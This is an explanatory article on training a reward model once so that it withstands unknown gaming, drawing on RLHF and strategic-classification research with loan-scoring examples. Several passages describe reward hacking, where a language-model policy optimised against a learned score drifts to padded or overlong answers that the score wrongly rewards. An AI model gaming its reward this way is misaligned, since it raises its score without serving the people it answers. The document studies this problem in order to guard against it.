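# Training a Single Reward Model to Withstand Unknown Gaming

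## What does it mean to train a reward model only once?

A reward model is a learned function that scores an input or an output. Lenders and schools use such scores to make decisions about people. Language model developers use them to train a policy, which is a model that produces outputs or actions, until its outputs score well. In both cases, the score is a proxy reward that only approximates the true reward, which is what the designer wants, such as borrowers repaying their loans or answers helping the person who asked. Gaming means raising the score without raising the true reward. Researchers who work with trained policies mostly call this reward hacking.

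People who train machine learning models usually assume that the data after deployment will look like the data before it. Gaming breaks that assumption, because the score changes what people submit or what a policy produces. A designer who can retrain can observe the change and correct for it. In one-shot deployment, the designer commits to one reward model and never retrains it on the responses that follow. How well the reward model works then depends largely on the response model, an assumption about how people or policies will change once the reward model is fixed.

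We use two examples throughout. In the first, a bank scores loan applicants on how likely they are to repay, and the applicants want a better score. In the second, a developer trains an assistant, a language model that answers questions, on a score for how much people like its answers.

### Fitting a score to comparisons

The bank's records show each past client's financial features and whether the client eventually defaulted. The developer of the assistant has no such outcome to learn from, and people find it hard to put an absolute number on an answer, though they can more easily pick the better of two. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) built a reward model from such choices for simulated robots and Atari games, by showing contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asking which was better. For an assistant, the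 pair consists of two answers to the same prompt.

To turn choices into scores, developers commonly use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write $x$ for the prompt, $y_w$ for the answer that the person preferred, $y_l$ for the other one and $r$ for the score. The model takes the probability of that preference to be

$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

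Fitting means choosing the $r$ that makes the recorded choices most probable, or equivalently minimising the Bradley-Terry loss over $n$ comparisons:

$$L(r) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(r(x_i,y_{w,i}) - r(x_i,y_{l,i})\big).$$

If two answers score the same, the model predicts an even split, and if one leads by two points, it predicts that people will prefer that answer about 88% of the time. A comparison adds about 0.13 to the sum when the preferred answer leads by two points and about 2.13 when it trails by two, so fitting adjusts the scores most for pairs ranked in the wrong order. Christiano and colleagues compare the scale to Elo ratings in chess, where a difference in points predicts who wins.

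*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) describes how developers replace the output layer of a pretrained language model with one that returns a single number, then train the whole model on the comparisons. The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding the same constant to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the loss unchanged, and the data cannot fix the overall level of the scores. A more serious limit is that the comparisons cover only answers that someone generated and judged, so scores for other answers are extrapolations.

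### Training a policy on the score

The developer now wants an assistant whose answers score highly. Maximising the score alone tends to go wrong, since the policy can drift towards answers on which the reward model is mistaken. The usual remedy is a penalty for moving away from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the policy as it stood before this stage of training. With $\pi$ for the policy in training and prompts drawn from a distribution $\rho$, the objective is

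$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over answers drawn from $\pi$. The number $\beta>0$ sets how heavily $\pi$ is penalized for departing from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

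This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, collect the terms inside the outer brackets. They equal $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$, and the only part that depends on $\pi$ is a divergence, which reaches its minimum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore the reference policy with every answer reweighted by the exponential of its score. The constant that the comparisons could not fix disappears into $Z(x)$ and does no harm.

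Errors in the score remain, and their effect grows as optimisation gets stronger, which here means a smaller $\beta$. Suppose the reference policy gives a short correct answer four times as often as a padded one, and the reward model mistakenly scores the padded one a point higher. With $\beta=1$, the optimal policy still prefers the short answer, by about three to two. With the same reward model and $\beta=0.2$, it gives the padded answer about 37 times as often as the short one.

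### People who answer to a score

The loan applicants have no such formula. Their side of the problem has its own literature, strategic classification, which takes its name from Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*. They describe a game with two players. The first, whom they call Jury, publishes a classifier $f$ that accepts ($+1$) or rejects ($-1$). The second, Contestant, has features $x$ and may change them to $x'$ at a price $c(x,x')$, the cost function. A Contestant who plays the best response moves to

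$$\Delta(x) = \arg\max_{x'}\,\big[f(x') - c(x,x')\big].$$

Acceptance raises the first term from $-1$ to $+1$, so a rejected applicant will make any change that leads to acceptance and costs less than 2. Jury's payoff is the probability that the verdict on the changed features matches the truth about the original ones. The paper's motivating case is school admissions. The number of books in a household predicts how well a child does at school, and parents who learn this can fill an attic with unread books.

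The designer commits first and users respond, which economists call a Stackelberg game. What the designer can achieve depends heavily on what the designer knows. Suppose the bank accepts applicants at 600 points and each extra point costs an applicant 0.1. Everyone above 580 will then pay to reach the threshold. If the bank knows the price, it can raise the threshold to 620, so that only applicants who started above 600 get through, as it intended. Gaming then does not reduce the bank's accuracy, although applicants who started between 600 and 620 now have to pay to be accepted. Hardt and colleagues assume that both players know the cost function. Lenders also try to keep the classifier secret, but Hardt and colleagues call this defence fragile, since details leak and outsiders can often infer the rule from its decisions.

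Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, put the matter more generally. Their central device is the distribution map $D(\cdot)$, a function from a deployed model, with parameters $\theta$, to the distribution of data that it brings about. A designer should then judge a model by its loss $\ell$ on the data that follow from its own deployment, a quantity that they call the performative risk:

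$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

Strategic classification is the special case in which $D(\theta)$ comes from best responses. A person drawn from the original population makes the most profitable change to their features and keeps their original label. Perdomo and colleagues simulated this on a credit-scoring dataset, where a model predicts default and applicants want a low prediction. Applicants could change some features, such as the number of open credit lines, but not others, such as age. With a cost of $\|x'-x\|^2/2\varepsilon$, the best response on the changeable features is $x' = x - \varepsilon\theta$. Each of these features moves in proportion to its weight, so applicants most change the ones the model relies on most.

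The map also covers effects that involve no gaming. For example, a bank that predicts a high risk of default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

The difficulty of the problem depends on how well the designer knows the map. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey of the field, that a designer who can simulate the map can test many models without deploying them. Perdomo and colleagues generally assume the map is unknown. Data from before deployment are of limited help, because they come from the distribution that arose under an earlier model or under no model. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) observe in their survey *Performative Prediction*, which shares its main title with the original paper, that a designer can generally learn nothing from current data about how any other model would perform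 once deployed.

### Policies under optimisation

Formally, the assistant can be treated as another applicant, because every reward model $r$ leads to its own $\pi^*$, and so to its own distribution of prompts and answers. The penalty $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ acts as a cost function because, for some departures from the reference policy, it exceeds the gain in score.

The two differ in three important ways, however. First, an applicant starts from a particular financial situation and can afford only limited changes, at costs they don't control, whereas the developer chooses $\beta$ and can set it low. Second, applicants act on what they have heard about the score, which may be little or wrong, whereas training repeatedly uses the reward model to score the policy's own answers and adjusts the policy's parameters to raise that score. This can find a flaw in the reward model without any intention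 to deceive. Third, an applicant changes recognisable features, while a policy chooses among all the texts that the reference policy could produce. The optimum formula excludes any answer to which the reference policy gives probability zero, but language models give nearly every text some small probability.

### Planning for the worst case

A designer who cannot name the right response model can instead list those that seem possible. The resulting collection, whether of response models, data distributions or rewards, is an uncertainty set. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) chooses the model whose loss is lowest under the worst distribution in the set $\mathcal{U}$:

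$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{Q\,\in\,\mathcal{U}}\;\mathbb{E}_{z\sim Q}\big[\ell(z;\theta)\big].$$

In an invented example, the bank has two candidate scores and believes that applicants can easily alter either their credit lines or their declared income, but does not know which. The first score misjudges 5% of applicants if credit lines are easy to alter and 30% if income is. The second misjudges 12% and 14%. Under DRO, the bank chooses the second score because its worst-case error is 14% rather than 30%, regardless of how likely either case is. As long as the true response is in the set, the expected error will not exceed 14%. But if credit lines turn out to be the feature that is easy to alter, the bank's error will be seven percentage points higher than it would have been with the first score.

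DRO usually fixes the set $\mathcal{U}$ in advance, often as all distributions within some distance of the training data. With gaming, the set depends on $\theta$, which the designer chooses. In *One-Shot Strategic Classification Under Unknown Costs*, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld (2024) argue that a single guess at the cost function is unsafe, so they start from a set $C$ of possible cost functions. Each cost function $c$ in $C$ gives its own distribution map $D_c$, so the designer has to guard against every distribution in $\{D_c(\theta) : c\in C\}$.

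### When there is only one attempt

Planning for the worst case has drawbacks, and a designer who could try a score and then fix it would have less reason to accept them. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld describe several settings where this isn't possible. Redeployment may be too costly or technically impossible, as in financial regulation. Experimenting on the people concerned may be unethical. For example, a school system should not try out tests on its pupils to learn how they cheat. In other settings, such as environmental conservation, a single bad round does harm that later rounds cannot undo. Existing methods for unknown responses mostly learn over many deployments and guarantee that losses shrink over the rounds, which does little to protect the people affected by the first round.

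For the assistant the argument is weaker. The common procedure fits the reward model once and then optimises against it, but a developer can pay people to compare the policy's latest answers and retrain the reward model on those comparisons. Christiano and colleagues gathered comparisons throughout training and reported that this kept the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the learned score. Developers therefore often train an assistant's reward model only once to save money, not because they have to. They have no choice when new labels are too expensive or too slow to keep up, or when they publish a reward model for others to train on and never see the results.

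### Two kinds of ignorance

The bank and the developer are unsure of different things. The bank eventually learns who repaid, so it knows what it is trying to predict, but it does not know how applicants will change their features. Its uncertainty is about their response, and the natural uncertainty set contains cost functions or the distributions that follow from them.

The developer's position is nearly the reverse. Given the reference policy, $\beta$ and the score, the formula for $\pi^*$ gives the policy that training would reach at its optimum. Real training only approximates this optimum, and another developer might pick another $\beta$, so some uncertainty about the response remains. But the developer does not know the true reward on the answers that training will reach. Liu and colleagues distinguish an answer's unknown utility from its learned score, and note that a score can fit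 the recorded comparisons well while optimisation moves the policy to answers that were rare or absent among them. Repetitive and overlong answers are a familiar result. The natural uncertainty set here is a collection $R$ of reward functions $r$, and the designer may pick the policy directly by solving $\max_\pi \min_{r\in R} \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]$, with or without the KL penalty.

Planning for how applicants or a policy might change does not resolve uncertainty about which outcomes are good. A bank that has planned for every way applicants could rearrange their finances will still lend badly if its records count people as good borrowers when their loans simply haven't come due yet. Similarly, a developer who knows exactly how far a policy will move, and in which direction, still has to find out whether the policy's new answers are any good.

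## Why not train for the most likely kind of gaming?

Suppose the bank's records are reliable and it is unsure only how applicants will respond. It will usually have some idea of what applicants can change and at what cost, so it could pick the most plausible cost function, work out the resulting responses, and train the score against those. If the guess is exactly right, gaming does not make the score less accurate, as with the threshold of 620 points. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that this holds whenever the cost depends only on how far a person moves. They also prove two theorems about what happens when the guess is wrong.

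### How far applicants can move a score

Both theorems concern linear scores. The bank gives each feature a weight, collects the weights in a vector $\theta$, and accepts an applicant whose score $\theta^\top x$ is at least $T$. Changing $x$ to $x'$ costs $\|\Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x)\|$, where the cost matrix $\Sigma$ sets the price of moving in each direction. If $\Sigma$ is diagonal, each feature has its own price. With acceptance worth $u$, the largest rise in score that an applicant can afford is the reach, $k$:

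$$k = u\max_{\|\Sigma^{1/2}v\|=1}\theta^\top v = u\,\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\theta\|_*.$$

The maximum in the middle is the dual norm of $\theta$, the largest change in score that a move of unit cost can produce. With Euclidean length, it equals $\sqrt{\theta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\theta}$.

So for a given set of weights, the cost matrix matters only through the number $k$. An applicant gets in whenever their original score is at least $T-k$. A bank that wants to accept everyone whose original score was above zero should set $T=k$, which requires knowing $k$.

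### Two groups and two prices

Take any two different cost matrices, with costs $c_1$ and $c_2$, and any $\epsilon$ between 0 and ½. In Theorem 3.1, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld prove that some population has the following property. Each cost has a classifier that makes no errors under it. But every classifier that is perfect under $c_1$ misjudges a share $\epsilon$ of the population under $c_2$, and every classifier that is perfect under $c_2$ misjudges a share $1-\epsilon$ under $c_1$. (The printed theorem names $c_2$ for this last error too, but no classifier can be both perfect and wrong under the same cost, and the proof derives the error under $c_1$.)

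The proof constructs a population, starting from weights $\theta$ for which the two costs give different reaches, say $k_1=4$ and $k_2=1$. Everyone who would repay has an original score of exactly $+1$, and everyone who would default has exactly $-1$. The combinations of features that give the same score form a plane, and each group spreads over the whole of its plane. Only a score with these weights, up to scale, can therefore separate the two groups perfectly, which leaves the bank only the threshold to choose.

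Under $c_1$ everyone can add 4 points, so defaulters can reach 3 and repayers 5, and a perfect threshold lies above 3 and no higher than 5. Under $c_2$ everyone can add 1 point, so defaulters can reach 0 and repayers 2, and a perfect threshold lies above 0 and no higher than 2. The two ranges do not overlap. If the bank plans for $c_1$ and sets the threshold at 4, but $c_2$ is true, it rejects everybody and its error is the share of repayers, $\epsilon$. If it plans for $c_2$ and sets the threshold at 1, but $c_1$ is true, it accepts everybody and its error is the share of defaulters, $1-\epsilon$. When the groups are equally large, either mistake gives an error of 50%, the same as tossing a coin. When only a tenth of applicants would repay, the second mistake gives an error of 90%.

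The same construction works for any two reaches as long as the gap between the planes is smaller than $k_1-k_2$, so the theorem covers even tiny errors in the cost matrix. The result is less alarming than it first looks because the population depends on the two costs. If they nearly agree, the planes must almost coincide. If the groups in the example were moved out to $+2$ and $-2$, a threshold of 2.5 would be right under both costs. Still, Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld note that a whole family of such populations exists and that the damage fades smoothly for populations close to them. They conclude that no guarantee is possible without assumptions about the data and about how far off the guess is.

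The construction also gives no reason to plan for both costs at once. In the example with scores of $+1$ and $-1$, no threshold on the score is right under both costs. The lowest error that a threshold can guarantee is $\epsilon$, which the bank could also get by rejecting every applicant.

*Learning Losses for Strategic Classification* (Lechner and Urner, 2022), from the same field, seems to show the opposite. It describes responses with a manipulation graph, which records which features a person could present in place of their own. It defines a measure of similarity between such graphs and shows that small changes in the graph have little effect on what a designer learns. The two results need not conflict, because a small change in a cost matrix can greatly change who crosses the threshold, as on the two planes, where it moves a whole group across.

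### Two bell curves

Theorem 3.2 drops the hand-built population for one that statisticians use all the time. The two classes are equally common. Features follow a normal distribution around $+\mu$ for people who would repay and around $-\mu$ for people who would default, with variance $\sigma^2$ in every direction. The best score then measures how far an applicant lies in the direction of $\mu$. Scale its weights to length one, and write $k$ for the true reach, $\hat k$ for the reach that the bank assumes, and $\delta=|\hat k-k|$. The bank has unlimited data and finds the best classifier for its assumed cost. Compared with a bank that knows the true cost, its error is higher by

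$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|}{\sigma}\right)-\frac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|-\delta}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{\|\mu\|+\delta}{\sigma}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $z$.

A one-dimensional example shows where this comes from. Let good borrowers score around $2$ and bad borrowers around $-2$, both with variance 1. If nobody could game, the bank would accept everyone above 0 and misjudge 2.3% of each group. Suppose it instead assumes a reach of 1 and sets the threshold at 1. If the true reach is 2, everyone who started above $-1$ gets in, including 15.9% of the bad borrowers. The bank also accepts nearly all of the good borrowers it would otherwise have turned away, but they were only 2.3% of good borrowers. The overall error rises from 2.3% to 8.0%.

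| True reach | Lowest original score that gets in | Bad borrowers accepted | Good borrowers rejected | Extra error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% | 0 |
| 2 | −1 | 15.9% | 0.1% | 5.7 |
| 3 | −2 | 50.0% | under 0.1% | 22.7 |
| 5 | −4 | 97.7% | under 0.1% | 46.6 |

The loss grows slowly at first and then quickly as the mistake gets larger. A mistake of 0.1 points adds about 0.05 percentage points of loss, because few people score near the middle. When the mistake reaches 2 points, which is the distance from the middle to a class mean here, half of the bad borrowers get in. When it is much larger than that, nearly everyone gets in.

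### Cheap features do the most damage

The reach depends on the inverse of the cost matrix, so errors in low costs matter far more than errors in high ones. Suppose acceptance is worth 1 to an applicant, and the bank estimates that changing one feature costs 1 per unit and changing another costs 0.1. The bank would then expect the applicant to be able to move the first feature by up to 1 unit or the second by up to 10. If both estimates are 0.05 too high, the true costs are 0.95 and 0.05, and the applicant can actually move the first feature by about 1.05 units or the second by 20. The bank has underestimated the first movement by about 0.05 units and the second by 10.

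Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld express this through the smallest eigenvalue of $\Sigma$, which measures how hard it is to move in the easiest direction. That direction may combine several features. When the classes are well separated, an error of the order of $\|\mu\|$ times the product of the true and guessed eigenvalues is enough to lower accuracy by about 25 points. If both eigenvalues are near 0.01, that product is about 0.0001.

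Adding features tends to increase the extra error. By their rough estimate, $\delta$ grows with the sum of the errors in inverse cost over all directions, so every added feature can contribute. In examples that they plot, the extra error climbs rapidly towards one half as the number of features rises. Suppose the class means stay at a distance of 2 from the middle and every feature counts equally. Changing the first feature costs 1 per unit, the second ½, the third ⅓ and so on, with costs combined by Euclidean length. If the bank overestimates every cost by 10%, accuracy falls by 0.04 points with one feature, 1.8 points with ten and 47.7 points with a hundred. The percentage error in the costs is the same in each case, but the true reach grows from 1 to about 58, so the same relative error becomes a much larger absolute one.

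This growth depends on the new features being easier to change than the old ones. If all the features were equally hard to change, the reach in this example would not depend on how many there were. But a score built on hundreds of features will probably include some that take almost no effort to change, such as a self-declared job title, and the bank is unlikely to know exactly how hard each one is to change.

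### Assuming the strongest gaming

If underestimating gaming is dangerous, the bank might overestimate it on purpose. It could assume that features are easier to change than they probably are, set the threshold accordingly, and accept being a little strict. Security engineers often reason this way, and it would work if only undeserving people changed their features.

But a good borrower whose score falls just short will also make the effort to cross the threshold, which corrects a mistake the bank would otherwise have made. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld call this beneficial strategic response, and a bank that overestimates everyone's reach expects more of it than will occur. In the two-plane population, the bank that planned for the longer reach rejected every repayer. In the normal population, the formula depends only on the size of $\delta$, so guessing too high does exactly as much harm as guessing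 too low. If the true reach is 1 and the bank assumes 2, it turns away 15.9% of good borrowers instead of 2.3%. If it assumes 5, it turns away 97.7%.

Good borrowers who are still accepted also have to do more to get in. With a true reach of 1 and a threshold of 1, about 14% of good borrowers have to change their features to be accepted. With a threshold of 2, about 34% do, not counting those who are now shut out. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden as the average cost that deserving people bear to be accepted, and proves in general that it never falls as the threshold rises. The institution's benefit rises with the threshold up to a point and then declines, so extra strictness past that point hurts both sides.

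The two mistakes are symmetric because rejecting a good borrower and accepting a bad one are counted as equally serious. A bank that loses the whole loan on a default but only the interest on a refusal should be more cautious and lean towards a high guess, though how far still depends on the true reach.

### What a rough model is good for

*Plug-in Performative Optimization* (Lin and Zrnic, 2023) is more favourable to imperfect response models. In its method, the designer first deploys a range of randomly chosen models and records the data that results from each. The designer then uses these records to fit a response model from a family simple enough to estimate, such as one in which a single number sets how easily people can change their features. Finally, without any further deployments, the designer computes the model that would do best if the fitted response model were correct.

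The family may not contain the truth. Lin and Zrnic therefore split the error in two. Misspecification error is the largest gap, over all models that the designer might deploy, between the true performative risk and the risk that the best-fitting member of the family predicts. Statistical error comes from fitting that member with limited data. They prove that

$$\text{excess risk}\;\le\;2\,(\text{misspecification error}+\text{statistical error}).$$

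Suppose the predicted risk is never off by more than ε, and the designer picks the model with the lowest predicted risk. That model's true risk can be at most ε higher than predicted, and the best model's true risk can be at most ε lower than predicted, so the designer's choice is at most 2ε riskier than the best model.

Some kinds of misspecification are therefore tolerable. Suppose that 95% of applicants behave as the response model predicts and the other 5% do anything at all. With enough data, the bound of Lin and Zrnic limits the extra error to 20 percentage points, which is loose but holds for any population of applicants. The alternative is to learn the best model purely by trial, with no assumption about responses. This avoids misspecification but is very slow. The excess risk of one such method shrinks like $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $n$ is the number of observations and $d$ the number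 of parameters. With nine parameters, halving that risk takes roughly a thousand times as much data, while halving the statistical error of the plug-in method takes roughly four times as much.

Lin and Zrnic also tested the method on 5,000 simulated people with five features each. Their response model assumed that the effort of changing a feature grows with the square of the change. When the true exponent was also 2, the excess risk quickly fell towards zero, but when it was 2.5 or 3, the method settled short of the best model. Simple retraining, which ignores that people respond, also ended at a suboptimal model, and a search that assumed nothing about responses improved only slowly. Lin and Zrnic conclude that a misspecified response model can do far better than such strategies if it isn't too far off. They add that the method may be of little use to a designer who knows almost nothing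 about how people respond, and that a coarse model can misrepresent some demographic groups.

None of this contradicts the hardness results. On the two-plane population, a bank that plans for $c_2$ expects no errors but has an error rate of $1-\epsilon$ under $c_1$. The misspecification error is then at least one half, so the bound allows any error rate. The two papers also make different comparisons. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld compare a wrong guess with perfect knowledge of the cost, and by that standard it can do very badly. The same guess may look good compared with ignoring gaming. In the one-dimensional example, a bank that ignores gaming leaves its threshold at 0, which is the same as assuming a reach of zero. If the true reach is 3, that bank loses 39.8 points, while one that wrongly assumes a reach of 1 loses 22.7. In that population, any guess below twice the true reach does better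 than ignoring gaming.

The larger difference is that Lin and Zrnic let the designer observe how people game a score and then adjust it. For threshold scores like the bank's, they estimate the reach from the number of people who end up exactly at the threshold. If the bank in the example tried out its threshold of 1, it would expect to find about 8% of applicants there. With a true reach of 3, it would find 33%. From that one trial it could work out the reach and raise the threshold to 3, which would remove the whole loss of 22.7 points. A bank that deploys only once also sees the 33%, but too late to change the threshold.

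Even a correct estimate can go out of date, because using a score changes the demand for each way of gaming it, and the price. Alhanouti, Bayraksan and Naghizadeh (2026), in *Robust Strategic Classification under Decision-Dependent Cost Uncertainty*, give the example of colleges that made admission tests optional during the COVID-19 pandemic. Demand and prices for test preparation fell in the following years, while families spent more on essay coaching and extracurricular activities. In their method, the college plans for this shift and then chooses a new rule once it sees the new costs. In one-shot deployment, the first rule has to work both before and after the costs change.

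A designer who trusts the probabilities can still justify training for the most likely kind of gaming. Suppose the reach in the one-dimensional example has an 80% chance of being 1 and a 20% chance of being 5. Assuming a reach of 1 loses 9.3 points on average, and no other threshold does noticeably better. Assuming 3 loses 22.7 points whichever reach is true. Assuming 1 is therefore better for a lender that opens many separate markets and can absorb a failure in some of them. But if a bank with a single deployment assumes 1, it has a 20% chance of accepting nearly every applicant who would default, and the 80% figure is a guess that the bank has not been able to check.

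## How does training against a whole set of responses work?

The bank can write down a range for each price and train its score against the worst cost those ranges allow, instead of guessing one cost. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld show that for linear scores, the whole set of costs reduces to a range of values for a single number, the reach. Without this reduction, training could take a lot of computation, because a hundred features have a hundred unknown prices, and the worst combination depends on the weights, which change at every training step.

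### From a set of costs to a range of reaches

Their method covers costs of the form

$$c(x,x') = \phi\big(\|\Sigma^{1/2}(x'-x)\|\big),$$

where $\phi$ is any function that never decreases and the norm can be Euclidean length, the sum of the absolute changes, or any other $p$-norm. The function $\phi$ allows effort to grow faster or slower than distance. With $\phi(r)=\ln(1+r)$, for example, each further step costs less than the one before. About $\phi$ and the value of acceptance $u$, the bank needs to know only $u_*$, the longest move that is worth making, which is the largest $r$ with $\phi(r)\le u$. With the logarithmic cost and $u=1$, that is $e-1$, or about 1.72.

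The uncertainty is in $\Sigma$, which Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld take to be diagonal with entries $\sigma_i^2$, so that $\sigma_i$ acts as the cost of changing feature $i$ by one unit. The designer sets a lower and an upper limit for each entry, and the uncertainty set $C$ contains every combination within those limits. A diagonal matrix cannot express cases where changing some features together may cost less than changing them separately. The results still hold if some cost in the set gives the same reach as the true one.

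The previous section used the formula for the reach without proving it. The proof, which is Lemma 2.3 in the paper, takes only a few lines. An applicant can make any change $v$ with $\|\Sigma^{1/2}v\|\le u_*$, and the change raises the score by $\theta^\top v$. Write $w=\Sigma^{1/2}v$. The applicant then chooses $w$ with $\|w\|\le u_*$, and the rise in score becomes $(\Sigma^{-1/2}\theta)^\top w$. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest possible rise is

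$$k(\theta) = u_*\,\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\theta\|_*.$$

The formula for the reach divides each weight by its feature's price, so the reach is longest when every price is at its lower limit and shortest when every price is at its upper limit. Prices in between give every reach in between, so the unknown prices reduce to a single interval of reaches, however many features there are. Suppose a score gives credit lines a weight of 0.3 and declared income a weight of 0.4, $u_*$ is 1, and the bank believes each feature's price is between ⅓ and 1 per unit. With Euclidean length, the reach is $\sqrt{0.3^2+0.4^2}=0.5$ at the high prices and 1.5 at the low ones.

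The interval depends on the weights. Moving weight from features that are easy to manipulate to ones that are harder to manipulate shortens the reach and makes the bank less uncertain about it.

### A loss that includes the reach

Training also needs a loss that changes gradually with the weights, and a count of errors changes in jumps. For classifiers, the usual substitute is the hinge loss, $\max\{0,\,1-ys\}$, where $s=\theta^\top x+b$ is the score with bias $b$, and $y$ is $+1$ for people who would repay and $-1$ for people who would default. The bank accepts applicants with $s\ge 0$, so the threshold from the earlier examples is now $-b$. The loss is zero only when the score is at least $1$ for someone who would repay, or at most $-1$ for someone who would default.

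Levanon and Rosenfeld (2022), in *Generalized Strategic Classification and the Case of Aligned Incentives*, found that margins can become meaningless when the hinge loss is applied to the features each applicant would have after responding to the model. An applicant who games the score goes only as far as the threshold and ends up with a score of zero. A defaulter who started 0.1 below the threshold and another who started 0.9 below it therefore both have a loss of 1, although a much smaller change in the bias would keep the second one out. A small change in the weights can also make an applicant start or stop gaming, which makes the loss jump.

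Levanon and Rosenfeld therefore keep the original features and add the reach to the score. They call the result the strategic hinge loss. Their basic version adds $2\|\theta\|_2$, which is right for a plain Euclidean cost when acceptance is worth 2. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld replace this with the reach under any cost in their family:

$$\ell^{\,c}(\theta,b;x,y) = \max\big\{0,\;1-y\,(\theta^\top x+b+k(\theta))\big\}.$$

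This adds the full reach to everyone's score, including people who would not change anything. It doesn't alter any decision, because an applicant gets in whenever the original score plus the reach is at least zero. The loss is always at least as large as the error it replaces, which is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one, so a low average loss guarantees a low error rate under that cost.

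For a defaulter the loss rises with the reach, and for a repayer it falls, since a repayer with a longer reach can more easily correct a mistaken rejection. The bank then solves

$$\min_{\theta,\,b}\;\max_{c\in C}\;\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell^{\,c}(\theta,b;x_i,y_i).$$

### Four applicants

An invented example with one feature shows what this objective rewards. Two defaulters have feature values of −2 and −0.5, and two repayers have 0.5 and 2. The weight is 1, the reach is somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and the bank chooses only the bias. The table gives the total loss over the four applicants.

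| Bias | Reach 0.5 | Reach 1 | Reach 1.5 | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| −1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| −2 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.5 |

A bias of 0, which would be right if nobody gamed the score, does well at the shortest reach and badly at the longest. With a bias of −1, as the reach grows, the loss on the defaulter at −0.5 rises exactly as fast as the loss on the repayer at 0.5 falls, so the total stays at 1.0.

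The bias of −2 matters most for a bank that is tempted to prepare only for the strongest gaming. At a reach of 1.5 it ties with −1, so a bank that considered only this reach would have no reason to prefer either. But if the reach turns out to be 0.5, the loss under −2 is two and a half times as large as under −1. For every reach strictly between 0.5 and 1.5, a bias of −1 also classifies all four people correctly, whereas a bias of 0 accepts the defaulter at −0.5 and a bias of −2 rejects the repayer at 0.5.

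All four applicants share the same reach here, as they do in the paper's objective. If reach could differ between applicants, the worst case for a bias of −1 would give the defaulters a reach of 1.5 and the repayers 0.5, for a total loss of 2.0.

### Finding the worst reach

During training, the bank has to find the worst cost for its current weights. Rosenfeld and Rosenfeld do this with a routine called MaxLossCost, which relies on each applicant's loss being a simple function of the reach when the weights are fixed. A defaulter's loss is zero up to a reach of $-1-s$ and then rises by one point for every point of reach. A repayer's loss falls at the same rate until the reach is $1-s$ and then stays at zero. The total loss therefore consists of straight segments, with a corner wherever a defaulter's loss starts rising or a repayer's loss stops falling.

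The routine computes the shortest and longest possible reach, sorts the corners, and moves from one to the next, updating the slope and recording the highest loss so far. In the example with a bias of 0, one defaulter's loss is already rising at a reach of 0.5, so the total grows by 0.5 up to a reach of 1. The other defaulter's loss then starts to rise too, and the total grows by 1.0 over the remaining half point. The routine then looks for prices that produce the worst reach by starting from the upper limits and lowering one price at a time. It takes time on the order of $nd+n\ln n$ for $n$ applicants and $d$ features, mostly to compute the scores and sort the corners.

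The bank can avoid sorting altogether, though the paper does not use this shortcut. Each applicant's loss is convex in the reach, meaning that its graph never bends downwards, so the total loss is convex too. A convex function on an interval is largest at one of the ends, so the bank only has to compare the total loss at the lowest prices with the total loss at the highest.

The shortcut works for the hinge loss but not for the number of wrong decisions. Suppose a defaulter has a score of −1 and a repayer has a score of −2. With a reach of 0.5, neither is accepted, so there is one mistake. With a reach of 1.5, only the defaulter is accepted, so there are two. With a reach of 2.5, both are accepted, so there is one. The hinge loss totals 3 at all three reaches. This is above the two mistakes at the middle reach, but only because the hinge loss is such a loose upper bound on the number of mistakes.

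### Why good borrowers make training harder

MaxLossCost chooses the cost for given weights. Choosing the weights is difficult for a different reason. The loss is not convex in the weights, so a method that keeps moving downhill can get stuck in a poor solution.

Repayers can make the loss non-convex. The reach is a norm of the weights, so it is convex. A defaulter's loss adds the reach and stays convex, but a repayer's loss subtracts it. For example, take a single repayer whose only feature is 0, with no bias, a price of 1 and $u_*=1$. The reach is $|\theta|$ and the loss is $\max\{0,1-|\theta|\}$. The loss is 0 at weights of −1 and 1 but 1 at their midpoint, and a convex function can't be higher at the midpoint than at both ends.

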